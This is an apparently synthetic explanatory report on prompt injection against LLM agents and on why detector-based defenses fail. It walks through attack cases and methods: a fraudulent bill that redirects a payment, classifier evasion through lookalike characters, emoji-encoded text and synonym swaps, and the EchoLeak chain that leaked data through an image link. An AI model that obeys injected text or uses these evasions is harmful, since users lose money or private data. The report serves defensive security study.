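# Defenses against prompt injection that depend on the attacker revealing itself

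## Prompt injection and the defenses that need the attacker to show itself

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker plants text where the model will read it, and the text makes the model follow the attacker instead of its user or operator. Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, one day after Riley Goodside posted examples of it. Goodside had asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to write something else, and the model followed it.

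In 2022 the damage from prompt injection was a silly sentence, but developers have since connected models to email, files and payment systems, so a successful injection can set off real actions. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, told a security conference in 2026 that the problem remains unsolved at the architectural level (Infosecurity Magazine, *Infosecurity Europe*, 2026). That July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four research teams that had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days, all through the same flaw. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

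Many of the defenses that researchers and companies have proposed against prompt injection work only when something reveals the attack: its wording, its behavior under a test, the role it appears to speak in, or an intention that somebody states. The obvious response for an attacker who knows this is to hide those signs.

### How an agent reads

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as email or payment and reading what they return. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this loop into six steps, two of them optional. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file. The agent receives the user's request and a system prompt written by the developer. It may fetch background documents from a database, and it may write out some reasoning. The model then produces a tool call, which is a structured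 request to run a named tool with given arguments. Here, the request is to open the file. Ordinary software runs the tool. The result, here the text of the bill, is added to everything already in the agent's working memory, and the loop begins again. On a later pass, the model calls the payment tool with an account number and an amount as arguments.

The vulnerability comes from the model's working memory, called the context. A conventional program can take commands and data through separate inputs, but a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that software splits text into before the model processes it. Applications give the sequence some structure by inserting role tags, which mark whether a stretch of text comes from the system, the user, the model or a tool. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026),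 the tags should convey that system text outranks user text, and that the model should treat text from a tool as information and never as commands. Researchers call such a ranking of sources an instruction hierarchy.

But the tags are more tokens in the same sequence, and the model has to learn in training to respect them. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model has no separate categories for data and instructions. It only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far.

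Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website types database code into a field meant for, say, a username, and a carelessly written program pastes it into a command that the database runs. Programmers fixed this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as code. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because programs built on GPT-3 also worked by pasting strings together, and hoped in 2022 for a similar fix, with one slot for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 Willison had added a note calling that idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of language models.

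Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares prompt injection to a weakness in the telephone network of the 1960s. Playing a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone gave the caller free calls, and a plastic whistle from a cereal box happened to produce that tone. AT&T could change its signaling tones or try to keep them secret, but callers could always find another trick because the commands to the switch traveled along the same path as the voices. The lasting fix came in the 1980s, when a new standard moved the commands to a separate channel. Schneier doubts that today's language models can have the same fix, because they are meant to let data affect what they do. For example, an agent could not pay a bill if nothing in the file containing it could influence the agent's actions.

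### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types to the model, as Goodside did. It is indirect when the text arrives in outside content, such as an email, a web page or a file, so the attacker needs no access to the system. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a job description. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may treat the sentence as an instruction. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) was an early paper on indirect injection. Research has since moved toward this kind. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues sorted, 20 dealt with it, including most of the work specific to agents. Indirect injection matters most for agents because the user is the victim.

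Jailbreaking means getting a model to drop the safety rules its maker built into it, which in the stricter usage is different from prompt injection. Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Under Willison's definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins trusted text to untrusted text. But Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, which publish widely used catalogs of threats, both file jailbreaking under prompt injection. Ye and colleagues take a middle course and count a jailbreak as injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged role.

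A jailbreak usually asks for something harmful on its face, such as help making a drug, and a model can learn to refuse such requests whoever makes them. A prompt injection may ask for something that looks harmless, such as paying a bill, which is theft only because of who gets the money.

### A loud bill and a quiet bill

Suppose, then, that a stranger may have altered the file before the agent opens it. Take two versions.

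In the loud version, the stranger has added a passage telling the agent to disregard its user and send the money to a different account. In the quiet version, the stranger has only replaced the payment details. The file looks like any other bill, with a sum, a due date and an account number, but the account belongs to the stranger.

The loud bill contains plenty of evidence of an attack, because bills do not normally include text addressed to software or mention disregarding anyone. The quiet bill's text contains no such evidence. Its only instruction is the one implied by every bill, to pay, and the user did ask the agent to take the payment details from the file. Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop this attack, because the account number is data.

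A defense that a company offers for a payment agent should handle both bills, because in both cases text that the agent read made it serve a stranger, and the user lost the same amount of money. The quiet bill is arguably old-fashioned invoice fraud, which works on human clerks too, so calling it prompt injection may stretch the term. It can be caught, for instance by comparing its account number with the one on last month's bill. That check works because it relies on a record the stranger could not edit.

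Wang and colleagues call jobs like this one context-dependent tasks, meaning that the user has authorized the agent to decide what to do partly from what it finds along the way. They criticize existing benchmarks because most of the tasks in them are fully specified in the user's prompt. An agent can finish such tasks without outside content, whereas it needs that content to handle a bill. These benchmarks therefore make any defense that isolates or rejects outside content look better than it is.

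### The evil bit

*The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003) is a standing joke in computer security about defenses that rely on attackers to identify themselves. Steve Bellovin, then at AT&T Labs Research, published it on 1 April 2003 as a memo in the format used for the internet's technical standards. The memo addressed a real problem, which is that firewalls struggle to tell malicious packets, the small units in which data crosses the internet, from packets that are merely odd. It proposed using the last spare bit in each packet's header to show whether the packet was sent with evil intent (1) or not (0). Attack programs were required to set the bit to 1. Firewalls had to drop every incoming packet with the bit set to 1 and were forbidden to drop the others.

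In the memo's security considerations section, Bellovin notes, deadpan, that the scheme depends critically on somebody setting the bit properly. FreeBSD developers added support for the evil bit the same day and removed it the next.

A firewall that followed the memo would stop every packet with the bit set, and it would get a perfect score on a benchmark made of such packets. Its only weakness is the assumption that attackers will set the bit. Defenses against prompt injection can be tested for a similar weakness by asking whether they would still hold if the attacker's text looked exactly like honest content. A defense that fails this test is recognition-based, meaning that it protects only if something in the attack shows it to be an attack. A restriction-based defense instead limits what can happen after an attack has deceived the model, whether or not anyone notices.

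A bill that gives the attacker's account number but contains no command can get past each of these defenses. An injection classifier, a model that labels incoming text as safe or as an attack, has a fair chance of catching a bill with an explicit command but finds nothing to flag in this one. Trap tests, such as the known-answer detection examined in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025), give the text to a spare model along with a task whose answer the defender already knows. They treat a wrong answer as a sign that the text contained a command, so a bill with only an account number passes. Role tags correctly tell the agent that the bill came from a tool, but this doesn't help because the user wanted the agent to use what the tool returned. Other defenses ask the model or a tool to declare what it intends to do and check the declaration, but an agent that has accepted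 the bill as genuine will declare that it intends to pay it.

Restriction-based defenses assume that the deception has already worked. Willison quotes the principle behind a 2025 collection of design patterns by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, which is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action. Google's account of its own agent security, which Willison also discusses, gives a milder example. Software outside the model intercepts each action the agent requests and checks it against fixed rules, which might block any purchase above $500 and require the user's confirmation for purchases between $100 and $500. Such a spending limit doesn't depend on the attacker revealing itself, because it applies to a fraudulent bill whether or not the wording is suspicious. But it would also allow a fraudulent bill for $90, so how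 much protection it gives depends on the rule.

Real attackers do not need a disguise as good as the quiet bill. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads its user's email, had classifiers meant to stop injections before they reached the underlying model. Willison recounts that researchers at Aim Labs got past them with an email whose malicious instructions were phrased as if for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI.

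### Whether the dependence is a matter of degree

Proponents of classifiers and role tags can reply that the comparison with the evil bit is unfair. Bellovin's scheme required attackers to set the bit themselves, and nobody expects that of a prompt injector. A classifier infers malice from the text, much as a spam filter does, and spam filters are useful even though spammers do not cooperate. The application sets the role tags, so the attacker has no control over them. On this view, every defense that inspects an attack relies on some difference between the attack and honest traffic, and these defenses' dependence on the attacker's behavior differs only in degree.

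Defenses that need the attacker to show itself differ roughly in how hard it is for the attacker to remove the telltale sign. Changing the wording takes almost no effort. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases for this reason, since there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Role tags should be much harder to get around, because the provider controls them. But Ye and colleagues found that models largely infer the source of a text from how it sounds, and tend to go by the style when it conflicts with the tag. The provider's control of the tags does little good if the model relies on style, which the attacker controls. Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, quotes Ye and colleagues' verdict that role tags were "a formatting trick that became the security architecture".

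A better argument for the objection is that hiding limits what an attacker can do. Text that must pass for honest content can only steer an agent toward actions that honest content might lead to. The quiet bill can redirect a payment that the user had already ordered, but it cannot get the agent to forward the user's mailbox to a stranger, because no ordinary bill leads to that. If recognition-based defenses forced every attacker into a complete disguise, they would considerably reduce the problem. David C wants design effort to go mainly into limits that do not rely on a model, but still recommends techniques that make injection harder. The same post advises developers to log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries and may be visible during the early ones.

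This is limited comfort for a payment agent, since the redirected payment is what the attacker wants. The Copilot email also got through even though it was far from fully disguised.

How well a defense works then depends a good deal on how many tries the attacker gets. Willison argued in 2023 that a fix that works 99% of the time is not good enough in security, because someone will look for the remaining 1%. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 100, that is about 63%. In practice, attempts are rarely independent, so the chance is lower than the formula suggests if the attacker sends the same email a hundred times, and can be higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

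### How researchers score a defense

Studies often report both the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is carried out, and clean utility, which is the share of ordinary tasks that the defended agent completes when no attack is present. Both measures are needed because an agent that refuses to open files has an attack success rate of zero on malicious bills but also can't pay legitimate ones. When Wang and colleagues compared eight defenses, they found that some of those that police the agent's actions kept attacks out by refusing so early that the agent was unusable for complex tasks. They also measured the time and tokens that each defense used.

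An attack success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing which attacks were tested. A static attack is a fixed text written without regard to the defense under test. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defense and tries again. Someone could test a payment agent on a thousand bills containing conspicuous attacks, each with different names and sums, and accurately report a success rate of zero. That result would not show whether the agent could resist a bill containing a subtle attack.

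Of the 37 attack papers in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 14 use automated search to find text that gets through, while defenses and benchmarks still mostly test against handwritten templates. Wang and colleagues warn of a "false sense of security". Ye and colleagues cite work in which human testers and adaptive attacks reached success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect scores on injection benchmarks.

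## Classifiers that read incoming text for signs of attack

An injection classifier checks outside text for attacks before the agent reads it. When a payment agent opens a file, for example, ordinary software first sends the text to the classifier, which returns a score for how likely the text is to contain an attack. If the score is below a threshold the developer has set, the software passes the text to the agent. If the score is higher, the software blocks the whole document, or cuts out the suspicious passage and passes on the rest. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless text.

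Classifiers are convenient because a developer can put the same one in front of any model without retraining the model. A small classifier takes only about 15 milliseconds per text.

### What the classifiers learn from

Many injection classifiers are small encoders, language models that label a passage instead of writing text. Developers typically start with a general-purpose encoder, such as Microsoft's DeBERTa, and fine-tune it (train it further) on examples of attacks and harmless text.

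Meta's *Prompt Guard* product page offers the second version of its classifier in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Meta trained both on a large collection of known attacks. According to the model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the data also includes injections that Meta generated and examples from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attacked earlier versions. For the first version, *Prompt Guard 86M* lists a mix of public datasets containing ordinary web text, user prompts, injections, and jailbreaks.

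The security company ProtectAI has released its classifiers but not the data used to build them. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) complained that the same was true of every existing classifier they examined, and they published everything about their own, later renamed PIGuard. They collected 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, mostly from 20 public datasets. Some formats that attackers favor, such as spreadsheet files, were rare in those datasets, so Li and Liu used a language model to write 435 more injections across 17 formats.

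Other filters use a full-sized language model. *PromptArmor* (2025) asks an off-the-shelf model whether a document contains an injected instruction and, if so, to extract it. Software then deletes the extracted passage and gives the rest to the agent. The filtering model also receives the user's task, so it can detect instructions unrelated to that task. DataFilter, as *PISmith* (2026) describes it, also removes the parts of a document that look malicious and keeps the rest.

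A text is labeled as an attack in a training set only if somebody has recognized it as one. A fraudulent bill in which only the account number is wrong would probably be labeled harmless, if it was included at all. A classifier's training examples of attacks are therefore skewed towards those that are easy to recognize.

### How often they are wrong

Li and Liu compared several detectors on attacks, on ordinary harmless text, and on a test set of their own called NotInject. To build it, they looked for words that are much more common in attack datasets than in harmless ones, such as "ignore", and had a language model write 339 innocent sentences containing them. These are some of their results:

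| Detector | Attacks caught | Ordinary harmless text passed | Harmless text with trigger words passed | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 97.1% | 26.8% | 0.9% | 15 ms |
| ProtectAI v2 | 48.6% | 86.2% | 56.6% | 16 ms |
| Lakera Guard (commercial) | 53.2% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 710 ms |
| GPT-4o, used as a filter | 79.1% | 90.8% | 86.7% | 7,907 ms |
| PIGuard | 77.4% | 85.7% | 87.3% | 15 ms |

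The first Prompt Guard detected by far the most attacks because it flagged almost everything, including harmless text. Choosing a classifier from the first column alone would therefore be a mistake.

PIGuard reduces false alarms caused by trigger words. A single word cannot be a prompt injection, so the method feeds a trained classifier every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time, and records which ones the classifier flags. The method then generates 1,000 harmless texts containing those words, adds them to the training data and retrains the classifier from scratch. This raised the share of harmless trigger-word sentences that passed from 64.3% to 87.3%, and slightly raised the share of attacks caught.

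When attacks are rare, even a much better classifier than any in the table would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that a company's agents read 1,000,000 documents, of which 100 carry an injection, and that the classifier catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents. It would catch 99 of the 100 attacks, but it would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 clean documents. Slightly under 1% of its 10,098 alarms would be real.

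In general, if a share *π* of documents carries an attack, and the classifier catches a share *d* of attacks and wrongly flags a share *f* of honest documents, the share of alarms that are real is *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*). When *π* is tiny, this share depends mostly on *f*. For half of the alarms in the example to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one honest document in 10,000.

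The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. If the software blocks every flagged document, the company loses 9,999 harmless ones to stop 99 attacks. If a person checks each alarm for one minute, the work takes 168 hours, or more than four working weeks, and the reviewer sees about a hundred false alarms for each true one. Removing only the flagged passage does less damage than blocking the whole document, provided that the passage did not matter. Attackers may target a company heavily enough to make injections much more common than one in 10,000, in which case a larger share of the alarms would be true.

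The 1% false-alarm rate is generous compared with the rates in the table. With PIGuard's figures, the same million documents would produce 77 true alarms and about 143,000 false ones. Li and Liu's benchmark text is probably harder to classify than a company's everyday mail, so the real number of false alarms might be far lower, but even a large drop could leave too many to manage.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports that a naive search for injections on the public web mostly turned up harmless research papers, teaching posts and security articles about prompt injection. The team needed three stages to get usable results. Software picked out pages with known attack phrases, Google's Gemini model judged whether the suspicious text fit the page's subject, and people reviewed what was left. Human review works for a one-off study, but an agent that is waiting to pay a bill cannot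 hold every flagged document until a person has read it.

### Position, trigger words and topic

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* that many false alarms come from accidental regularities in the training data rather than from real ambiguity in the text. If the attacks in a dataset usually appear late in the prompt, or usually contain certain words, a model can do well in training by learning the position or the words, without learning anything about intent.

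The researchers tested this with only harmless text and tried to vary one feature at a time. They examined five external classifiers and two methods, StruQ and SecAlign, that fine-tune the agent's own model to ignore instructions in outside content. The models were Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, both fairly small and now old.

To test the effect of position, the researchers put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt and asked for both answers. On questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, the undefended Mistral model gave no answer to the first question 2.7% of the time and no answer to the second 2.3% of the time. With SecAlign, these figures were 1.1% and 89.6%, and with StruQ they were 2.4% and 62.2%. In a further test with five questions in a row, the StruQ model answered far less often from the second question onwards, while the undefended model kept answering.

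The Llama results show a similarly large gap, with StruQ failing on 6% of opening questions and 90% of the following ones, but they are weaker evidence. In the Llama prompts, the later question was in a field that StruQ and SecAlign reserve for outside data. These methods train a model to ignore instructions in that field, so a model that skipped the question was arguably behaving as trained. In the Mistral prompts, both questions were in the user's own message, so this explanation does not apply.

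For trigger words, Li and colleagues took the hardest part of NotInject, 113 harmless prompts with three trigger words each, and compared the results with those on ordinary harmless text. ProtectAI v2 flagged 13.8% of the ordinary text and 53.9% of the trigger-word prompts. But the two sets differ in more than the trigger words. A cleaner test came from deleting the trigger words from the same 113 prompts and running the classifiers again:

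| Classifier | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged after removal |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Trigger words account for most of the false alarms from ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2. They explain little for the other three products, whose classifiers must have reacted to something else in these sentences. Li and colleagues' summary, that surface tokens drive the rejections, therefore fits only two of the five products. Prompt Guard 2 flagged about 13 of the 113 prompts, an improvement on its predecessor, which flagged nearly all of NotInject. Lakera Guard's 58.5% is hard to reconcile with Li and Liu's earlier test, in which it passed 87.6% of the full set. Prompts with three trigger words are harder, and the product may have changed between the tests.

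The evidence on topic is the weakest. Li and colleagues report that defended models did worse on three reasoning benchmarks far from the subject of their defense training. Llama-3's average accuracy, for example, fell from 31.6% to 22.4% with SecAlign. Li and colleagues did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, so the drop could reflect general damage from fine-tuning. Three of the four averages for defended models also match, to within rounding, the averages from the two-question test, so both sets may come from the same runs.

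Li and colleagues did not run attacks, but an attacker can also use such features. If a defense has learned that attacks come late in a prompt and contain certain words, the attacker can put the instruction early and choose other words.

### The same sentence from two senders

Better training data could remove some of these shortcuts, but the classifier still could not determine who has the right to give the order, because the text does not contain that information.

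An agent should follow the instruction "Please send last month's bank statement to the address below" if the user types it, but not if it arrives in an email from a stranger. The characters are identical in both cases, so a classifier that sees only the characters must give both the same label. If a share *q* of the occurrences of a sentence is hostile, the classifier will be wrong about that sentence at least min(*q*, 1 − *q*) of the time, no matter how large it is or how much data it was trained on.

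A developer can partly avoid this problem by running the classifier only on outside content and treating every instruction there as an attack. But legitimate outside content is full of instructions. Bills include payment instructions, colleagues ask for files, and software manuals are mostly instructions. A user who tells an agent to deal with the morning's email wants it to act on some of the instructions in it. Checking where content came from also doesn't help detect a fraudulent bill with no obvious signs of attack, since a legitimate bill would come from outside too.

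PromptArmor improves on reading the text alone by also considering the user's task. If the user asked for a summary of a web page, a request in the page to send a bank statement stands out, even in polite and ordinary words. But the method depends on a mismatch between the task and the instruction. If the user asks to have a bill paid, a fraudulent bill with no obvious signs of attack creates no such mismatch.

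OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks the company sees in practice increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. One such attack, which outside researchers reported in 2025, was an email written as a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. It mixed routine action items with a request for an employee's details and a statement that the reader's assistant was already authorized to process them. The attack worked in half of OpenAI's tests with a user who had asked for thorough research on the day's emails. OpenAI says classifiers usually miss such fully developed attacks because spotting them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

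That email mentioned an assistant, so its disguise was imperfect, and a classifier trained on similar examples might well do better. But other attackers would use different stories, and some of those stories would be true in emails from honest senders.

### Changing the text until the classifier passes it

Attackers can also keep the instruction but change how it is written. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tried this against six products, including Microsoft's commercial Azure Prompt Shield, in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*. They altered 476 injection prompts and 78 jailbreaks in two ways.

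Twelve techniques changed the characters. Some swapped letters for lookalikes or inserted invisible characters, and others hid text inside the codes attached to an emoji. Eight other techniques changed the words. They measured how much each word swayed the classifier's decision, then repeatedly replaced the most influential words with synonyms or misspellings and checked the classifier's response. The table gives the average share of altered injections that each product labeled harmless. The sixth product detects only jailbreaks.

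| Product | Character changes | Word changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 88.0% | 14.8% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 77.3% | 95.2% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 72.0% | 62.9% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 70.4% | 2.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 20.3% | 67.9% |

An attacker would pick whatever works best, so the averages overstate how well the products work. Prompt Guard was almost immune to changes of wording but vulnerable to changes of characters, while ProtectAI v2 was nearly the opposite. Text hidden in emoji codes got past every product every time.

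Hackett and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the classifier gave the wrong label, so their rates do not measure how often an agent would have obeyed the altered text. They argue that language models can usually still read it. Some of the character tricks are easy to counter, since software can strip out invisible characters before the classifier runs. Meta also changed how Prompt Guard 2 splits text into tokens so that it would resist broken-up words and inserted spaces. These fixes do not work on changes of wording, because the altered text is ordinary language.

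Hiding a classifier's confidence score gives limited protection. Azure Prompt Shield returns only a label, so an attacker can't use its score to find which words matter. Hackett and colleagues therefore ranked the words with ProtectAI v2, which anyone can download, and used the ranking against Azure Prompt Shield. Seven of the eight word-changing techniques then succeeded more often on injections. The highest success rate of any technique rose from 70.0% to 73.1%, and one of the weaker techniques rose from 62.0% to 72.1%.

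### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organization's mail, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the Aim Labs researchers' own account of the email that got past Copilot's classifiers because its instructions were addressed to the human recipient.

The rest of the attack did not depend on getting past a classifier. The email was long and covered many office topics, so that Copilot would retrieve it in answer to many ordinary questions, even if the employee had never opened it. Once in the model's context, the email instructed the model to find the most sensitive information there and add it to a web address. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites, but it did not recognize a less common way of writing them. The researchers wrote the link as the address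 of an image, which a browser fetches without a click. The browser would fetch images only from approved sites, but the researchers found an approved Microsoft Teams address that passed requests on to any other site.

*EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral's case study of the flaw, also lists evading Microsoft's classifier as one of the bypasses in the chain. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw and confirmed that it affected no customers.

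Ravia blames the shortage of good training data, given how many topics, tones and languages an injection can use. He calls detecting such an email inherently difficult, "though not completely unattainable". That seems fair, because the email told its reader to collect secrets and put them in a web address, which is an unusual request to make of an employee. A classifier trained on the right examples could have caught it.

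Aim Labs, which sells its own protection, recommends looking for something other than suspicious wording. In Ravia's view, the warning sign was that an email from outside the organization was used to try to access data inside it. A system can check for that only if it tracks where each piece of text came from.

### Limits in principle

A better classifier might avoid each of the failures described so far, but two groups of researchers have argued that no improvement would be enough for at least some kinds of filtering.

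*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies any mechanism that decides which strings may go into a model or come out of it. Its first argument uses Rice's theorem, a result from computability theory. The theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Text that a model reads can contain a program, or step-by-step instructions that amount to one, so no filter can correctly judge every such text by what it would do.

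The theorem concerns idealized computers with unlimited memory and programs of any length. Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real prompts and computers, which are finite. The theorem also concerns perfect judgment over all programs, and virus scanners, which are subject to the same theorem, still catch many viruses.

Their other main argument concerns model outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, such as a cipher, and that the user can decode the result. It also assumes that a forbidden text stays forbidden when encoded, since the user can recover it. If a filter permits some outputs and forbids others, some code will always turn a forbidden text into a permitted one. Any permitted output might then be an encoded forbidden text, which the filter should have forbidden. A consistent filter must therefore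 permit all outputs or none.

The proof is valid, but it uses a strict standard, under which an output is forbidden if any code could link it to forbidden content, however unlikely it is that anyone used that code. A practical filter could work with probabilities instead. Glukhov and colleagues also say they have not proved that filtering inputs is impossible, and classifiers for prompt injection mostly filter inputs. The argument does apply to filters on an agent's output. If an attack has already deceived an agent into sending data out, a filter that scans the outgoing message for secrets may miss them because they are encoded.

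Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that there are language models for which no sufficiently fast filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but take a known amount of computing time to solve.

The attacker picks two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, multiplies them to get *n*, and picks a random number *r*. The puzzle is to find the remainder when *r* raised to the power 2ᵗ is divided by *n*. Without the primes, the only known way is to start with *r* and square *t* times, and extra processors do not help because each squaring needs the previous result. The attacker knows the primes and can replace the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder on division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), which gives the answer in a few steps.

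The attacker then encrypts a harmful instruction with a key derived from the puzzle's answer. With some further work, the puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like random bits. A language model uses random bits to choose among possible next words, so the attacker supplies these bits as the randomness for an ordinary generator of innocent prompts. The resulting prompt is as natural as any other from that generator.

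The target model recovers the bits from the prompt, does the *t* squarings, decrypts the instruction and carries it out. A filter without time for *t* squarings cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues extend the idea to some filters that edit prompts as well as block them, roughly as PromptArmor and DataFilter do.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide random bits in. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model, which is true of a small encoder guarding a large model. Its most demanding assumption is that the target model runs the decoding procedure. Ball and colleagues build such a model to prove that one can exist, but concede that its behavior may be contrived. They do not show that any model in use behaves this way, and a developer who trusts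 a model's maker has little reason to expect it. Their broader conclusion that no filter outside a model can make it safe goes further than the theorem.

They reply that contrived weaknesses tend to become real, and cite a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in which an attacker used a flaw that had looked theoretical to steal more than $60 million. The emoji trick is much simpler than their construction, but both rely on something the model can read and the filter cannot. That gap is likely wherever a small, cheap filter guards a large and capable model. The theorem would not apply to a filter as capable as the model, but such a filter would cost about as much to run and would be another language model reading the attacker's text.

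### Crude attacks on the public web

The best argument for classifiers is that many real attackers do not try to evade them. Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Many of the injections it found were pranks, such as hidden text telling AI assistants to change their tone. Some site owners wanted assistants to recommend their business or add context to summaries. Others wanted to keep AI agents away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading.

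Google found a small number of attempts to steal data, and several sites with commands meant to delete the files on a visitor's machine. It judged these attacks unsophisticated and the deletion commands unlikely to succeed. It did not see significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as ones using the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. A classifier with a long list of known attacks would presumably stop most of what Google found, and it is worth using because it takes only a few milliseconds per page.

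Google's study is good evidence that crude attacks exist, but it provides very little evidence of how common subtle ones are. The software began by selecting pages that contained well-known attack phrases, so it would have missed an injection worded like the EchoLeak email. Google says that its method may miss uncommon signatures, and the archive leaves out most social media and all private email. OpenAI, which sees attacks on its own products, describes more skillful attackers, though it also says that most of the attempts it knows of to make ChatGPT leak information fail because the model refuses.

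Crude attacks are becoming more frequent. Google repeated its scan on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it did not publish the underlying counts. It expects attacks to grow in number and quality because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use their own agents to do the work.

The companies that build these filters make fairly modest claims about them. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta's paper on a guardrail system for agents, describes the system as a final layer of defense that is needed because no deterministic solution exists. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on."

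## Tests that an injected instruction is expected to fail

Some detectors give a text to a model in a trial run and check what the model does, whereas a classifier examines the text itself. In principle, a trial run catches an injected instruction however it is worded, as long as the model follows it.

### Known-answer detection

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) credits known-answer detection to a 2022 post by Yohei Nakajima. In the usual version, software picks a secret key of seven random letters and tells a separate model to repeat it once and ignore the text that follows, which is the document under test. If the key is missing from the model's output, the software concludes that the model followed an instruction in the document and blocks the document.

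Let *g* be the detection model, *k* the key, *s*(*k*) the instruction to repeat the key, and *x* the document, and let ‖ mean that one text follows another. The rule is then:

*D*(*x*) = contaminated if *k* ∉ *g*(*s*(*k*) ‖ *x*), and clean otherwise.

If a bill openly tells the agent to disregard its user and send the money to a different account, a susceptible model follows that passage, writes something about a payment and leaves out the key, so the software blocks the file. If the stranger has changed only the account number, only the ordinary request for payment competes with the instruction to repeat the key. The model returns the key, and the agent receives the file and pays the stranger. A detection model that reacted to the request for payment would block honest bills too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may flag harmless instructions.

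Known-answer detection relies on a model's weakness to injected instructions, so it needs a model that reliably follows them, which ordinary models do not. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the method with an ordinary model wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean texts and missed up to 21% of the injections from one automated attack.

### DataSentinel's training game

DataSentinel fine-tunes the detection model to be more susceptible to injection. The training simulates a game. An attacker looks for a contaminated document *x*′ that makes the detector return the key and also makes the agent's own model, *f*, produce the output *y* that the attacker wants. The defender adjusts *g* so that it loses the key on contaminated documents and returns it on clean ones. If ℓ is a loss, a number that shrinks as a model's output gets closer to a given target, and *t* is the user's task, the game is:

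min over *g* of { average of max over *x*′ of [ −ℓ(*k*, *g*(*s*(*k*) ‖ *x*′)) − *α*ℓ(*y*, *f*(*t* ‖ *x*′)) ] + *β* × average of ℓ(*k*, *g*(*s*(*k*) ‖ *x*)) }

The two terms in square brackets represent the attacker's goals of evading the detector and controlling the agent. The last term penalizes the detector for losing the key on clean documents. The weights *α* and *β* balance the terms.

Nobody can solve this exactly, so training alternates between the attack and the detector for three rounds. In each round, an algorithm searches for a string to put between the clean text and the injected instruction, and the detector then trains on the results. Training took about three hours on one graphics card and cost $0.90. The finished detector missed at most 7% of injections from nine existing attacks and wrongly flagged at most 1% of clean texts. Those texts were short benchmark items such as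 news sentences and film reviews, so the false-alarm rate could be higher on bills or software manuals.

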